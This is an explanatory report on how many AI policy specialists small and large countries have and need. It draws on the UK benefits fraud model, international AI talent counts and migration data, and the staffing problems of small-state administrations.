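# Specialist AI policy expertise in small and large countries

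## What is AI policy expertise, and what do governments need it for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy expertise is the knowledge a government needs to judge whether an AI system works, what the law should require of its makers and users, and whether a public body should buy it. People with this knowledge work in ministries, regulators, universities, law firms and companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven countries and the European Union (EU), lists fraud detection, translation and the allocation of public resources among the tasks that agencies already give to AI. Someone has to approve the use of AI for each of these tasks before it begins.

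Screening benefit claims for fraud is a useful case because the British government has published a good deal of its reasoning. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, a benefit mainly for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to cover them until their first regular payment. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, counted about 100,000 suspected false claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the 18 months after applications moved online. DWP introduced several new controls, including a machine learning model (software that learns patterns from past cases) that scores each request for risk. The riskiest requests go to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

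DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives the department's answer for 2024–25 on whether it should keep such a model. That year, it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

Answering this question first required statistics. DWP's analysts compared groups of claimants on two rates: how often the model marked a group's requests as high risk, and how often an employee then refused a marked request. They divided each group's rate by the largest group's, so that 1 means parity, and treated ratios outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. If both rates are high, the department attributes the extra referrals to fraud in those claims. If only referrals are high, the model is sending too many honest people for checks. Non-UK nationals and claimants aged 45 and over fit the second pattern, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

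A reader also has to see a weakness in the method: it counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the payment, so mistaken refusals make the model look more accurate. DWP mixes randomly chosen requests in with the risky ones without telling employees which are random. This stops employees from deferring to the model, but it cannot correct errors they would have made anyway.

Applying the Equality Act 2010 takes different knowledge. The Act protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but DWP could test the model on only one of them, age, because too few of the claimants marked as high risk had answered the department's optional equality questions. In evidence to Parliament quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International said that DWP may have built systems "untestable for discrimination". Someone with legal training has to say whether missing data excuses a public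 body from its duty. Someone who knows casework has to explain another problem, which DWP itself points out. People who commit fraud lie about their circumstances, so a false request can resemble honest requests from a particular group. A high rate for that group is therefore not evidence against its members.

DWP told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests, and that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more. Trendall could not establish what the model cost. The department estimated fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 at between zero and £60 million. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives an estimate of £9.7 billion for overpayments across all benefits except the State Pension in 2025–26. Even a perfect model for advances could therefore prevent less than 1 percent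 of that amount.

DWP decided to keep the model and retrain it. Its main argument was that the model finds risky requests about three times as well as random selection does, while demanding evidence from everybody would slow down every honest claimant. That is a real gain in targeting, but without the cost nobody outside the department can tell whether it pays. (The savings figure predates a letter on the model's effectiveness that DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) put before the same parliamentary committee in July 2026.)

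Much smaller countries face the same decision. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty International found that the tools of Denmark's welfare agency risk discriminating against migrants and people with disabilities, and Sweden's social insurance agency defended keeping the details of its own system secret. Denmark has about six million people to Britain's nearly seventy million, but a Danish official still needs to understand everything on the list above.

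### Four kinds of specialist, three tasks

An AI policy specialist is someone who can apply knowledge of AI to a government's decisions. Prabhakar and colleagues include officials, lawyers, auditors and experts in the field where a system operates, as well as researchers and engineers. But a gifted engineer who has never had to connect a test result with a legal duty or a budget is not yet a specialist in this sense.

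Four kinds of AI policy expertise recur. A technical evaluator tests a system and judges what the results mean, as DWP's analysts did with their two rates. A regulator or lawyer knows which duties apply and what evidence would prove a breach. A strategic analyst compares the options, asking for example whether a fraud model would work better than more staff, or how far a country should depend on foreign suppliers of AI. A buyer writes the contract and makes sure the state gets access for testing, the data it needs and a way to leave the contract. One person may do more than one of these jobs, and in a small administration often has to.

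AI policy specialists help governments evaluate, regulate and procure AI systems. Evaluating means finding out what a system does, both before and after people start relying on it. Regulating means setting and enforcing rules for others. Procuring means choosing and buying a system, watching how it performs, and deciding when to change or retire it.

The tasks depend on each other, because neither a buyer nor a regulator can hold a supplier to a standard that nobody can test. A ministry can decline to buy a product it does not understand, but a regulator must deal with whatever companies put on the market.

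### The national pool and the people a state can reach

The national pool is all the specialists who live in a country, whether or not they work for the government. The state employs some of them and can call on others, including academics, consultants, think tanks, and campaigners who examine a ministry's statistics without being asked. In the British case, groups had pressed for the full fairness assessment for some time before DWP released it. A researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, then questioned whether such small savings justified the tool.

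Governments also rely on outside organisations to fill in the details of their own rules. Siddhi Pal, who leads AI workforce research at the European think tank Interface, gives an example in Diplomatic Courier's *No Good AI Governance Without Good Measurement* (April 2026). The EU's AI Act has required organisations since February 2025 to ensure that staff who work with AI are adequately trained in it, but nobody had agreed on what that training should cover. The European Commission developed a framework with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Code.org, an education charity.

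A government that uses outside experts still needs staff who can ask the right questions and judge the answers. Without such staff, a country can have many AI experts and a government that gets little help from them. ThePrint (2026), an Indian news outlet, describes roughly this situation in India. It reports that India ranked second in the world in 2025 for the number of people who write AI research or invent AI systems, but passed one AI-related law between 2016 and 2025 and has few institutions for AI policy.

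The contrast is suggestive, but both measures behind it are imprecise. Researchers and inventors are not policy specialists, and the number of laws is a poor measure of what a state can do, since a government may prefer guidance or existing law. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Britain relies largely on regulators it already had.

The pool of specialists in a poorer country can shrink. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how large technology companies in richer countries offer salaries and equipment that employers in poorer ones cannot match. A poorer country's government then competes for specialists with both its own private sector and foreign firms.

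### Country size and governance capacity

Country size can mean territory, economic weight or population. Public administration researchers mostly use population because, as Jugl explains in *Country Size and Public Administration*, it is a proxy for the number of people a state could hire, the number and complexity of social ties, and the range of preferences among citizens and officials. All three affect how an administration works. Territory has much less effect on whether a ministry can find a lawyer who understands machine learning.

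Some studies count a country as small if it has fewer than 1 million inhabitants. Others set the limit at 1.5, 2 or 3 million, and many of the researchers who use such limits admit that they are arbitrary. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, is small by all but the lowest of these limits, while Slovenia, with about 2.1 million, is small only by the highest. A civil service does not change abruptly when the population passes a limit, so Jugl treats size as a continuous scale, from Nauru and Tuvalu, with little more than 10,000 people each, to China, with about 1.4 billion. A study of "small states" is easier to interpret when the reader knows the countries' populations.

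Governance capacity is a state's ability to make decisions and carry them out, through its staff, money, institutions and legal powers. It is harder to measure than population. Most indexes score what a government has set up, such as strategies, agencies and laws. In *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, a study of national cybersecurity ratings, Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) point out that a country can earn a good mark for public awareness because it ran a campaign, regardless of what share of the population the campaign reached. They also cite a comparison of seven indexes of countries' readiness for AI, which found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 percent. Seven good measures of the same thing would agree far more closely, so a country's place in any single ranking is weak evidence.

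Population and capacity need separate treatment because they limit a government in different ways. Luxembourg is rich, but in Jugl's account it has roughly 600,000 inhabitants and too few officials to attend every EU meeting. Its officials choose the meetings that matter most and sometimes hand their role, even their vote, to Belgian colleagues. This observation goes back to a study from 2000, but the numbers behind it have not changed much. Money does not remove that limit, or at least not cheaply. A populous country with a weak administration has enough people, but the state has not created the posts, cannot pay for them or gives them no authority.

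A remedy for small size may do little for a lack of money. Borrowing a neighbour's official helps Luxembourg but would make little sense for India. Comparing a rich small country with a poor large one cannot separate the effects of size and wealth, because the countries differ in both. Small countries with little money, including several island states, face both limits.

### Why the knowledge ages

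A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that advanced model development remains concentrated in a small number of countries. Most governments must therefore judge systems built in other countries.

Their knowledge of those systems goes out of date quickly. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year, as The Decoder (2026) reported from the same survey, so evaluators could no longer use the test to rank the best models. New kinds of system also appear. By August 2026 Prabhakar and colleagues were describing agents, models that use other software and complete several steps before a person reviews the result, and found that existing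 policy often does not address who may authorise or interrupt them. An official who learned to supervise AI through DWP's main safeguard, in which an employee decides every referred case, would have to rethink that approach for an agent that acts before anyone reviews its work.

### The missing count

No published count of AI policy specialists by country seems to exist. Pal complains that governments are making policy for a labour market they cannot see, because national employment surveys were not designed to follow AI workers and most datasets lump different AI roles together. Her remarks concern technical staff, whom researchers track fairly closely, and policy staff are harder to track.

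Researchers use several stand-ins for AI policy expertise, and most of them count people who build AI. Stanford HAI publishes the number of AI authors and inventors in each country except China, using data from the company Zeki, which identifies them from research, data deposits and new models. The OECD combines online job advertisements with labour force surveys to estimate how many workers have the skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning to develop and maintain AI systems. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) tracks the movement of AI workers between countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, selects only American job advertisements for roles that contribute directly to the technical development of AI.

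Two other sources cover work closer to policy but don't break their figures down by country. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from an association of privacy professionals, found that 77 percent of organisations were working on AI governance, but it doesn't give the number of people doing that work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post, comes closest to a headcount. It estimates that about 500 full-time staff worldwide work on the policy, governance and advocacy side of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI, and lists them by organisation. The estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and the post describes its final figures as intuitive guesses. The list includes campaign groups and funders but omits DWP and nearly everybody else who regulates or buys AI for a government.

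The proxy measures are still useful, because a country with many AI engineers has more people who could become evaluators. They are much weaker evidence about lawyers, analysts and buyers, so a ranking based on them may misplace a country whose strength is in those roles. In the benefits case, the OECD's definition would cover the people able to build and retrain the model, but not the equality lawyer, the caseworker or whoever had to find out what it cost.

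## How many specialists does a country have, and how many does it need?

The nearest substitute for a count of AI policy specialists is the number of AI authors and inventors, from whom a government could recruit technical evaluators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives this number for 21 countries. Readers can also use the figures to separate population from wealth.

### Who is in the count

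According to an appendix in Stanford HAI (2026), Zeki, the company that supplies the data, leaves people who only apply existing technology off its list. It takes each person's country from their career history and assumes that people whose profiles stop changing still live in the last country listed. By 2025 it had identified 658,000 people in companies and academic institutions outside China. Researchers on a government payroll may therefore be missing, which makes the list less useful for counting the specialists a state already employs.

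In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of these AI authors and inventors, more than the next five countries together. India had 50,460, Germany 48,520 and the United Kingdom 34,370. Finland, near the bottom of the list, had about 4,380. The 21 national figures add up to about 523,000, so roughly a fifth of the people Zeki found do not appear under any country.

Density, the number of people per 100,000 inhabitants, puts the countries in a different order.

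| Country | Population (millions) | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9.0 | 9,980 | 110.5 |
| Singapore | 6.0 | 6,610 | 109.5 |
| Sweden | 10.6 | 8,520 | 80.6 |
| Finland | 5.6 | 4,380 | 77.6 |
| United States | 340 | 220,520 | 64.8 |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 34,370 | 49.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 10.9 | 3,090 | 28.4 |
| South Korea | 52 | 5,960 | 11.5 |
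| Japan | 124 | 6,280 | 5.1 |
| India | 1,460 | 50,460 | 3.5 |

Stanford HAI charts density for only 15 countries. The densities for South Korea, Japan and India come from dividing its counts by the populations in the table.

### Population and wealth

Finland and the United States are both rich, and the American population is about sixty times as large. Yet their densities of technical people are close, with Finland's a fifth higher, so a small population does not seem to lower that density.

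India has more than four times as many inhabitants as the United States but less than a quarter as many authors and inventors. Its density of authors and inventors is about one nineteenth of the American figure and one twenty-second of Finland's. The gap with Finland is even wider for people with doctorates, who make up 36 percent of Finland's authors and inventors and 19 percent of India's. The main reason is probably that India is far poorer and has less money for universities, laboratories and salaries. Wealth does not explain everything, however. Sweden and the United Arab Emirates are both rich and have just under 11 million inhabitants each, but Sweden's density is almost three times as high.

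The 21 countries include no small poor country, so the comparison that would matter most for this subject, between a small rich country and a small poor one, cannot be made. They include no small state at all by the limits that researchers use. The highest of those limits is 3 million inhabitants, and Finland, the least populous country in the data, has nearly twice that many. Any statement about Malta or Samoa has to extrapolate from countries at least ten times the size.

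The total number of specialists and their density also matter for different kinds of work. India's government has more people to recruit from than Germany's, and it could find a hundred good engineers if it had the posts and the money. Low density is a bigger problem when the work grows with the population, for example if every public hospital needs someone who can check an AI tool.

### Other counts, other answers

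Zeki's coverage of some countries is doubtful. Japan's density is about the same as Brazil's, which is hard to believe for a rich country with a large electronics industry. Stanford HAI's own patent figures add to the doubt. In 2024 Japan had 4.3 new AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants, close to the United States' 4.7, and South Korea had 14.3, the most in the world. Either Japan and South Korea have few inventors who are unusually productive, or Zeki misses many of them because less information about them is on the open web. The patent figures are also flawed, because they credit each patent to the country or region whose office first granted it. That may be why Switzerland, which ranks first for authors and inventors, ranks last among the 15 countries charted for patents.

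The definition of a specialist affects the totals even more than coverage does. The Korea Times (2025) reported that South Korea's central bank counted about 57,000 Koreans with skills in big data, cloud computing, deep learning and related fields in 2024, nearly ten times Zeki's figure for the country. Both figures can be right, because the bank's definition includes people who use AI tools at work as well as those who advance them.

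Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* gives the worldwide total in Zeki's 2025 report as around 800,000 people in 115 countries, again without China. A year earlier, according to the technology news site DIGIT, Zeki put the number of top AI professionals in the United States at 322,000. The 2025 US figure is about 100,000 lower, presumably because Zeki tightened its criteria, since the United States did not lose that many researchers in a year. A change in Zeki's totals from one year to the next is therefore poor evidence that a country has gained or lost people.

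Interface counts a much broader group. It used public professional profiles from September 2025, collected by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, and had a language model sort them into three tiers. The lowest tier covers people with an interest in AI or a non-technical job in the industry, the middle tier covers software developers and data scientists, and the top tier covers people who develop, apply or research deep learning. The total was 1.6 million people. The model's choices matched hand sorting for 80 of 100 profiles, which is accurate enough for national totals if the errors roughly cancel out.

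On this measure Singapore has 694 AI professionals per 100,000 inhabitants, Ireland 419, Switzerland 325, Luxembourg 318 and Israel 310. For Singapore, Switzerland and Israel these densities are three to six times Zeki's. India's total is only slightly below that of the United States, whereas in Zeki's data the United States leads by more than four to one. The gap differs because India's strength is in software and support work. Singapore and Switzerland still rank near the top of both lists, which is more reassuring than any of the individual numbers. Singapore's lead is partly due to its being a city. Interface finds 2,386 AI professionals per 100,000 inhabitants in San Francisco, so it would be fairer to compare Singapore with other cities.

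Interface covers 84 countries, including Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia and Slovenia, but not Malta, Iceland or any Pacific island state. It required at least 1,000 individuals per country, but does not appear to say whether they all had to be AI professionals. If they did, it is hard to explain why the list includes St Vincent and the Grenadines, where 1,000 AI professionals among about 110,000 inhabitants would be a higher density than in Singapore, which Interface ranks first in the world. For the smallest states, profile data may measure little more than where people say they live.

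LinkedIn's figures, which Stanford HAI also publishes, cover some small states. The share of LinkedIn members with AI skills or jobs is 2.1 percent in Israel, 1.8 in Singapore, 1.6 in Luxembourg and about 1.2 in Estonia. India's share is 1.0 percent, the same as Canada's. But LinkedIn members in poorer countries are a small and unusually educated part of the population, so the measure is misleading for comparing India with Estonia or Finland, though tolerable for comparing those two with each other.

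None of these counts includes China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, does include it, but covers only a small elite of people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that the study tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 authors from 2025, and that three-quarters of those tracked now work in China or the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that China's share rose from 27 to 41 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the American share fell from 46 to 34 percent.

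That leaves about 2,600 of these researchers for all other countries. Ma and Yang show only nine countries separately and put the rest under "Europe" or "rest of the world", so the results give no figures for individual small states. Their sample also has too many academics and too few people from industry. Their count is the narrowest measure of who could staff a ministry, but it gives a fair idea of how few people outside two countries work at the research frontier.

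Together, the counts are fairly good evidence that rich countries with five to ten million people have at least as many technical specialists per inhabitant as large rich countries. Luxembourg and Estonia suggest that this also holds for smaller rich countries, though the data are more limited. There is almost no evidence about small poor countries. Any single per-capita figure could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and all the figures cover only technical specialists.

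### Arrivals and departures

Stanford HAI also tracks net flow, the number of AI authors and inventors who move into a country minus the number who leave. Its 2025 figures are 26.0 for the United States, 5.2 for the United Kingdom, 2.1 for Denmark, –1.1 for Finland, –2.6 for Singapore, –7.1 for Canada and –16.9 for India. The chart gives no unit beyond "12-month rolling average", but all the published values are multiples of one twelfth, so they look like monthly averages. If so, the United States had a net gain of 312 people over the year, while India had a net loss of 203, Canada 85, Singapore 31 and Finland 13.

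These losses are small relative to the size of each pool, at about 0.5 percent for Singapore, 0.4 percent for India and 0.3 percent for Finland. In this data, small countries do not lose people at a markedly higher rate than large ones.

The 2025 flows are probably too low, though. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's AI ambitions face talent exodus*, an editorial on the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, gives monthly averages for 2011 to 2024 among 21 countries, presumably the same ones. The United States gained 197 top researchers a month, Britain gained 20 and South Korea lost 11. In Stanford HAI's chart for 2025, the corresponding figures are 26, 5 and –2. Movement in and out of three such different countries is unlikely to have shrunk by a factor of four to eight at the same time. A likelier cause, at least in part, is that Zeki leaves people in their last known country until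 they update their profiles, so it misses the most recent moves. Stanford HAI's headline that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80 percent in the last year may be exaggerated for the same reason.

South Korea lost a net 1,716 people between 2011 and 2024, equal to more than a quarter of the authors and inventors Zeki now finds there. The Korean central bank, counting more broadly, estimated that about 11,000 Korean AI professionals were abroad, or 16 percent of the AI workforce. It also estimated that Korea's wage premium for AI skills was the lowest among major advanced economies.

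Some of the change in the American position is real. Interface found that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in the period it has studied. Cuts to science funding have made the United States less attractive to students, and in September 2025 the American government announced a $100,000 fee on visas for skilled workers. Interface's data ends that month, so it doesn't show the effect of the fee.

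Much of the density of AI workers in rich small countries comes from people who grew up elsewhere. According to Interface, only 36 percent of Switzerland's AI workers took their first degree there, compared with 50 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Finland. The share of Ireland's AI workers who took their first degree in India rose from 22 to 30 percent in a year. Poor countries can educate people whom they never get to employ. Ma and Yang's 2025 sample included 411 elite researchers who had studied in India as undergraduates, and about 10 percent of them still worked there.

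Luxembourg had a net gain of 5.2 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, the highest of any country, according to LinkedIn data published by Stanford HAI. A second chart in the same chapter puts the gain at 7.8 and shows Estonia with a small net loss. So one rich European country with fewer than 1.5 million people can gain AI workers while another loses them, and a higher salary or a shared language with a neighbour may matter more than size. LinkedIn's data show Singapore and Canada gaining people, while Zeki's show them losing people, perhaps because LinkedIn tracks a wider group than researchers and inventors.

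Small poor countries face the heaviest outflow of skilled workers, although nobody has measured it for AI specialists. *How to Manage Government-Sector Remuneration and Staffing in Small States* (Carroll, Thévenot and Walker, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, cites St Kitts and Nevis, which has 2.4 nationals living abroad for every person at home. Palau competes with American wages for skilled staff, and its only institution of higher education is a community college. Carroll and colleagues accept that when competition for critical skills is this strong, a government may have to consider pay in other countries as well as in its domestic private sector when setting its own. They warn that this costs more and may draw people out of local firms.

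Losing a few specialists does more harm in a country that has only a small number, even if people leave at the same rate everywhere. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 percent of a country's authors and inventors know how to test AI models for security weaknesses, and that each has a one in ten chance of leaving in a given year. Britain would have about 344 such people and would lose around 34 a year, give or take ten, so its government could plan for the loss. A country of 550,000 people with as many authors and inventors per person as Finland would have four. In most years it would lose nobody, but in about one year in twenty it would lose at least two. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such year is around 40 percent, even if the country replaces every leaver within the year.

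### The minimum team

How many specialists a government needs depends on which of its tasks grow with the population. The work of inspecting AI systems in hospitals grows roughly with population, because larger countries have more hospitals. But thoroughly testing a general-purpose model takes as many people and as much time in Finland as in the United States, because the same model is sold in both.

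The fixed-cost argument can be written as a formula. Let P be the population, F the minimum team for work that doesn't grow with the country, and v the number of staff per inhabitant for work that does. The government needs F + vP people, or F/P + v per inhabitant. As P falls, F/P rises and v stays the same. If F were 100 and v were one per million inhabitants, the United States would need about 1.3 specialists per million people, and a country of 550,000 would need about 183 per million.

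Carroll and colleagues offer the best evidence that governments in general work this way. They define small developing states as low- or middle-income countries with fewer than 1.5 million inhabitants, and microstates as those with fewer than 200,000. On average, microstates spend 16.5 percent of GDP on government pay, compared with 8.6 percent in other small developing states, 8.2 percent in larger emerging economies and 6.2 percent in larger low-income countries. Microstate governments employ 18.7 percent of working-age people, compared with 8.9 percent in larger emerging economies. A regression on 189 countries from 1980 to 2022 also links smaller populations to higher spending on pay when income per person is held constant, although the relationship reverses at large populations. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a country needs a minimum number of staff whatever its size.

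Their figures fit the argument but do not prove it. The model explains only 11 percent of the variation in spending, and several microstates can afford large payrolls because they receive money from abroad. The Marshall Islands spends 22 percent of GDP on government pay with the help of American grants. Governments also hire people after an economic shock and then find it hard to let them go. Rich countries with fewer than 3 million inhabitants employ 13.9 percent of working-age people in government, only modestly more than the 12.5 percent in larger rich countries. So the steep rise in overall staffing seems to begin only at very small populations.

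A scarce skill can run short well before that point, because the general figures combine teachers and police officers, whose numbers grow with the population, with experts whose numbers do not. Carroll and colleagues describe small governments as too small to specialise. A government may critically need a lawyer with unusual expertise or an economist who builds models, but have too little work to justify a full-time post. Training courses also need a minimum number of participants. Officials in small governments take on several roles, and some critical tasks get less attention than they need. An AI regulator in this position would sometimes have too few people for its work, and sometimes too little of any one kind of work to occupy a specialist.

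### A team of one hundred

Suppose a government wants 100 technical staff to evaluate advanced AI systems. The number is a round assumption, not the size of a particular institute. The share of each country's measured pool this would require depends on the pool's size.

| Country | Measured pool | Share taken by a team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 0.05% |
| India | 50,460 | 0.2% |
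| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 0.3% |
| Finland | 4,380 | 2.3% |
| 550,000 inhabitants, Finland's density | 427 | 23% |
| 550,000 inhabitants, India's density | 19 | over five times the pool |

The country of 550,000 is hypothetical, though Malta is about that size. If it had as many AI researchers and inventors per person as Finland, it would have to hire almost a quarter of them, away from the universities and firms that train the next ones. If it had as many per person as India, it would have too few to fill the team even if all of them joined. Finland itself could staff the team, and India could do so with a negligible share of its specialists.

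These shares depend heavily on how the pool is defined. Interface's broad count gives Luxembourg 318 AI professionals per 100,000 inhabitants. At that density, the hypothetical country would have about 1,750, and the team would take 6 percent of them. Germany has just over 17,000 people in Interface's top tier, the researchers and engineers who work with deep learning, or about 20 per 100,000. At that density, the country would have around 112, and the team would need nearly all of them. The broad count includes many people who could not test an advanced model, so the realistic share is probably closer to Zeki's 23 percent than to 6 percent.

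A government can recruit only some of the specialists in its country, because many have better-paid jobs, lack the right experience or do not want to work for the state. If it could recruit one in twenty, a guess that may be generous, a team of 100 would require a pool of 2,000. A country with Switzerland's density of specialists would have that many at 1.8 million inhabitants, one with Finland's at 2.6 million, one with Britain's at about 4 million and one with India's at 58 million. Size and wealth can therefore substitute for each other to some extent, and a poor country of 50 million people may be less able to staff such a team than a rich one of 3 million.

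### Fewer firms and fewer tasks

One objection is that a small country has less to supervise, and it clearly does have fewer developers of the most capable models. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models released in 2025 lists seven places of origin: the United States with 50, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each.

The picture is less clear for ordinary AI companies. The United States had 1,953 newly funded ones in 2025, the United Kingdom 172, India 108 and Singapore 49. Singapore had about 0.8 per 100,000 inhabitants, more than the American 0.6 and over three times the British figure. A small country that attracts AI talent also attracts firms, and its regulator will be busy. Elsewhere the workload may be light, but foreign systems are still used. A bank in Malta can buy the same credit-scoring software as a bank in Germany,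 and someone has to judge whether it breaks the rules. Having fewer firms reduces vP but does not change F.

Declining a task altogether is better, because it removes F. Testing advanced models is the most obvious task to decline, since the results would be much the same wherever the tests took place, and a country can read what others publish. Building such models is another task a country can decline. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises developing countries that they can benefit from AI without building the largest general-purpose systems. The World Bank adds in the abstract (reprinted by the South African site Polity) that the research talent needed for frontier work is out of reach for most developing countries in the near term. This limit comes from a lack of wealth, and it applies to populous countries as well as to islands.

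Governments with few staff already make such choices. Carroll and colleagues describe how the Maldives and Seychelles put health and education first in their budgets. Health services and outcomes improved in both countries, but both now struggle with the cost. A finance ministry can defend ranking nurses and teachers above AI specialists, and AI policy will usually be a low priority in a poor small state.

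A country has to do some AI policy work itself. The World Bank warns that importing AI tools is not enough, because countries have to adapt them to local languages and institutions. Nobody abroad is likely to check whether a chatbot gives correct advice in Samoan about Samoan benefits. Legal duties can also set a minimum, since each EU member state has to name authorities under the AI Act, whatever its population.

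The remaining work needs far fewer people than a testing institute. A government that leaves model testing to others might keep two technical evaluators, so that one can cover for the other, alongside its lawyers, analysts and buyers. If the country of 550,000 had Finland's density of researchers and inventors, two people would be about 0.5 percent of the measured pool, and any competent administration could recruit them. With India's density, they would be one in ten of the pool.

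## What happens when a government depends on a few experts?

Key-person dependence means that a public function stops or weakens if one or two people leave. Two technical evaluators, for example, can cover for each other only while both stay in their jobs. This dependence can arise in any country, since a large ministry may also give a new subject to a single official, but in a very small state it affects nearly everything the government does. Everest-Phillips and Henry, in *Public Administration in Small and Very Small States*, note that Tuvalu had 387 civil servants when it became independent in 1978. Most research on such administrations deals with schools, finance and diplomacy, but the problems it describes probably apply to AI policy too, because they come from having too few people.

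### One official, many jobs

A small ministry has much the same tasks as a large one. Tonga's education ministry served a population of 97,000 with 76 staff, including nine drivers, a boat operator and one accounting officer, according to a staff list reproduced in *The Multifunctional Administrator* (Farrugia and Attard, 1989), a handbook for education officials in Commonwealth countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants. According to its opening chapter, *The Senior Education Administrator in Small States*, a director-general of education in such a country usually also runs youth services, sports, libraries and museums. An education officer may supervise every language taught in the schools, train teachers, prepare budgets and sit on purchasing committees.

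A multifunctional post combines tasks that a larger administration would divide among several specialists. An AI official in a small ministry might draft a law in the morning and read a hospital's contract for diagnostic software in the afternoon. Farrugia (1993) wrote in *The special working environment of senior administrators in small states* that senior officials in small states do not "enjoy the luxury of concentrating on one responsibility".

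Officials with so many tasks have less time for each. forum.lu's *How size matters*, an insider's account of Luxembourg's civil service, reports that several civil servants in France or Germany usually share the work on a single EU directive, while in Luxembourg one person does it all and handles two or three other directives at the same time. Sometimes a department drops a topic altogether, and nobody has time to work out the possible consequences. Because of the same shortage, Luxembourg sometimes leaves its seat at EU meetings to Belgian officials, as Baldur Thorhallsson documented. This is a sensible way to save staff time, but somebody in Luxembourg still has to read enough of the file to know that both countries want the same outcome.

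Work also piles up whenever the official goes abroad or takes leave. Farrugia and Attard observe that officials deal with small urgent matters first and put off difficult problems until a quieter time, which never comes. Preparing for a technology that may arrive in three years is likely to be put off too.

The job then comes to fit the person who holds it. Randma-Liiv (2002), in *Small States and Bureaucracy*, contrasts this with the textbook model, in which an organisation first defines a task and then looks for someone to do it. A small government creating a specialist post may have nobody who knows enough to write the job description, so the specialist decides what the job is. Officials also tend to favour the field they know best. An AI lead trained as a lawyer would probably produce a policy made up mostly of legal rules, and a successor trained as an engineer might have to start again.

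Officials in a small state often know each other from school or through family, and they settle many questions by phone or over lunch. Randma-Liiv cites an older study by Percy Selwyn, who argued that these decisions and the reasons for them often go unrecorded. A successor therefore inherits commitments without an explanation. Boswell, Jugl and colleagues (2024), in *Policy implementation and the socio-political geography of small island contexts*, count this informal know-how as a strength of small administrations, but it is a strength only while the person who has it stays.

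Specialists in a small government have many reasons to leave. A small ministry has few senior posts, so a capable official may reach the top early and have no further promotion available. Specialists also have no colleagues in their own field. Corbett, Veenendaal and Connell (2020), in *The core executive and small states*, interviewed 112 politicians, officials, journalists and others in Liechtenstein, Malta, St Kitts and Nevis, Suriname, Samoa and Solomon Islands, all with fewer than 1 million inhabitants. They describe officials moving to regional bodies, international organisations and aid agencies, which pay better. Some of these people still work on questions that matter to their country, but no longer for its government. They quote an earlier scholar, Randall Baker, who wrote that in such places "only a few brains need to be drained before a serious systemic crisis occurs".

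Some governments try to keep a specialist they depend on by creating a senior post for them, and Randma-Liiv mentions extreme cases in which the holder has no subordinates. This may work, but it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what.

### How long the post stays empty

Suppose a specialist stays five years on average and the ministry needs one year to find and train a replacement. The post is then empty for one year in every six, or 61 days a year on average. In general, if T is the average stay and R is the time needed to replace someone, the post is empty a fraction R/(T + R) of the time.

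If the ministry has several specialists who can do each other's work, and they come and go independently, the share of time when all of them are missing is the product of their individual shares. Two specialists who are each missing 1/6 of the time are both missing 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 of the time.

| Interchangeable specialists | Share of time with nobody | Average days a year | A gap occurs about once every | Average length of a gap |
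|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 61 | 6 years | 12 months |
| 2 | 1/36 | 10 | 18 years | 6 months |
| 3 | 1/216 | 1.7 | 72 years | 4 months |

The average does not show how the time without an expert is distributed. A country with one specialist goes without one for a whole year at a time, and that may be the year a new law takes effect. Hiring a second specialist removes most of the problem, and hiring a third helps much less.

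The specialists have to be interchangeable, though, and in a small administration they often are not. If a ministry has one lawyer and one engineer, and neither can do the other's job, it is without at least one of them 11/36 of the time, or about 112 days a year. A government that hires four people to get all four kinds of AI policy expertise has nobody to fill in when one of them is away.

Departures are not independent either. One bank or aid agency can hire both specialists. A change of government can remove both, and so can the end of the project that pays their salaries. When one leaves, the other does two jobs and may soon want to go as well. Three variations on the case of two specialists show how much this matters, assuming that the chance of leaving or of finding a replacement is the same in every month:

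- Half of each person's departures come from events that remove everybody at once, such as a change of government every ten years. Both posts are then empty 21 days a year instead of 10.
- The one who remains becomes twice as likely to leave. This gives 20 days.
- The ministry can find and train only one replacement at a time. This also gives 20 days.

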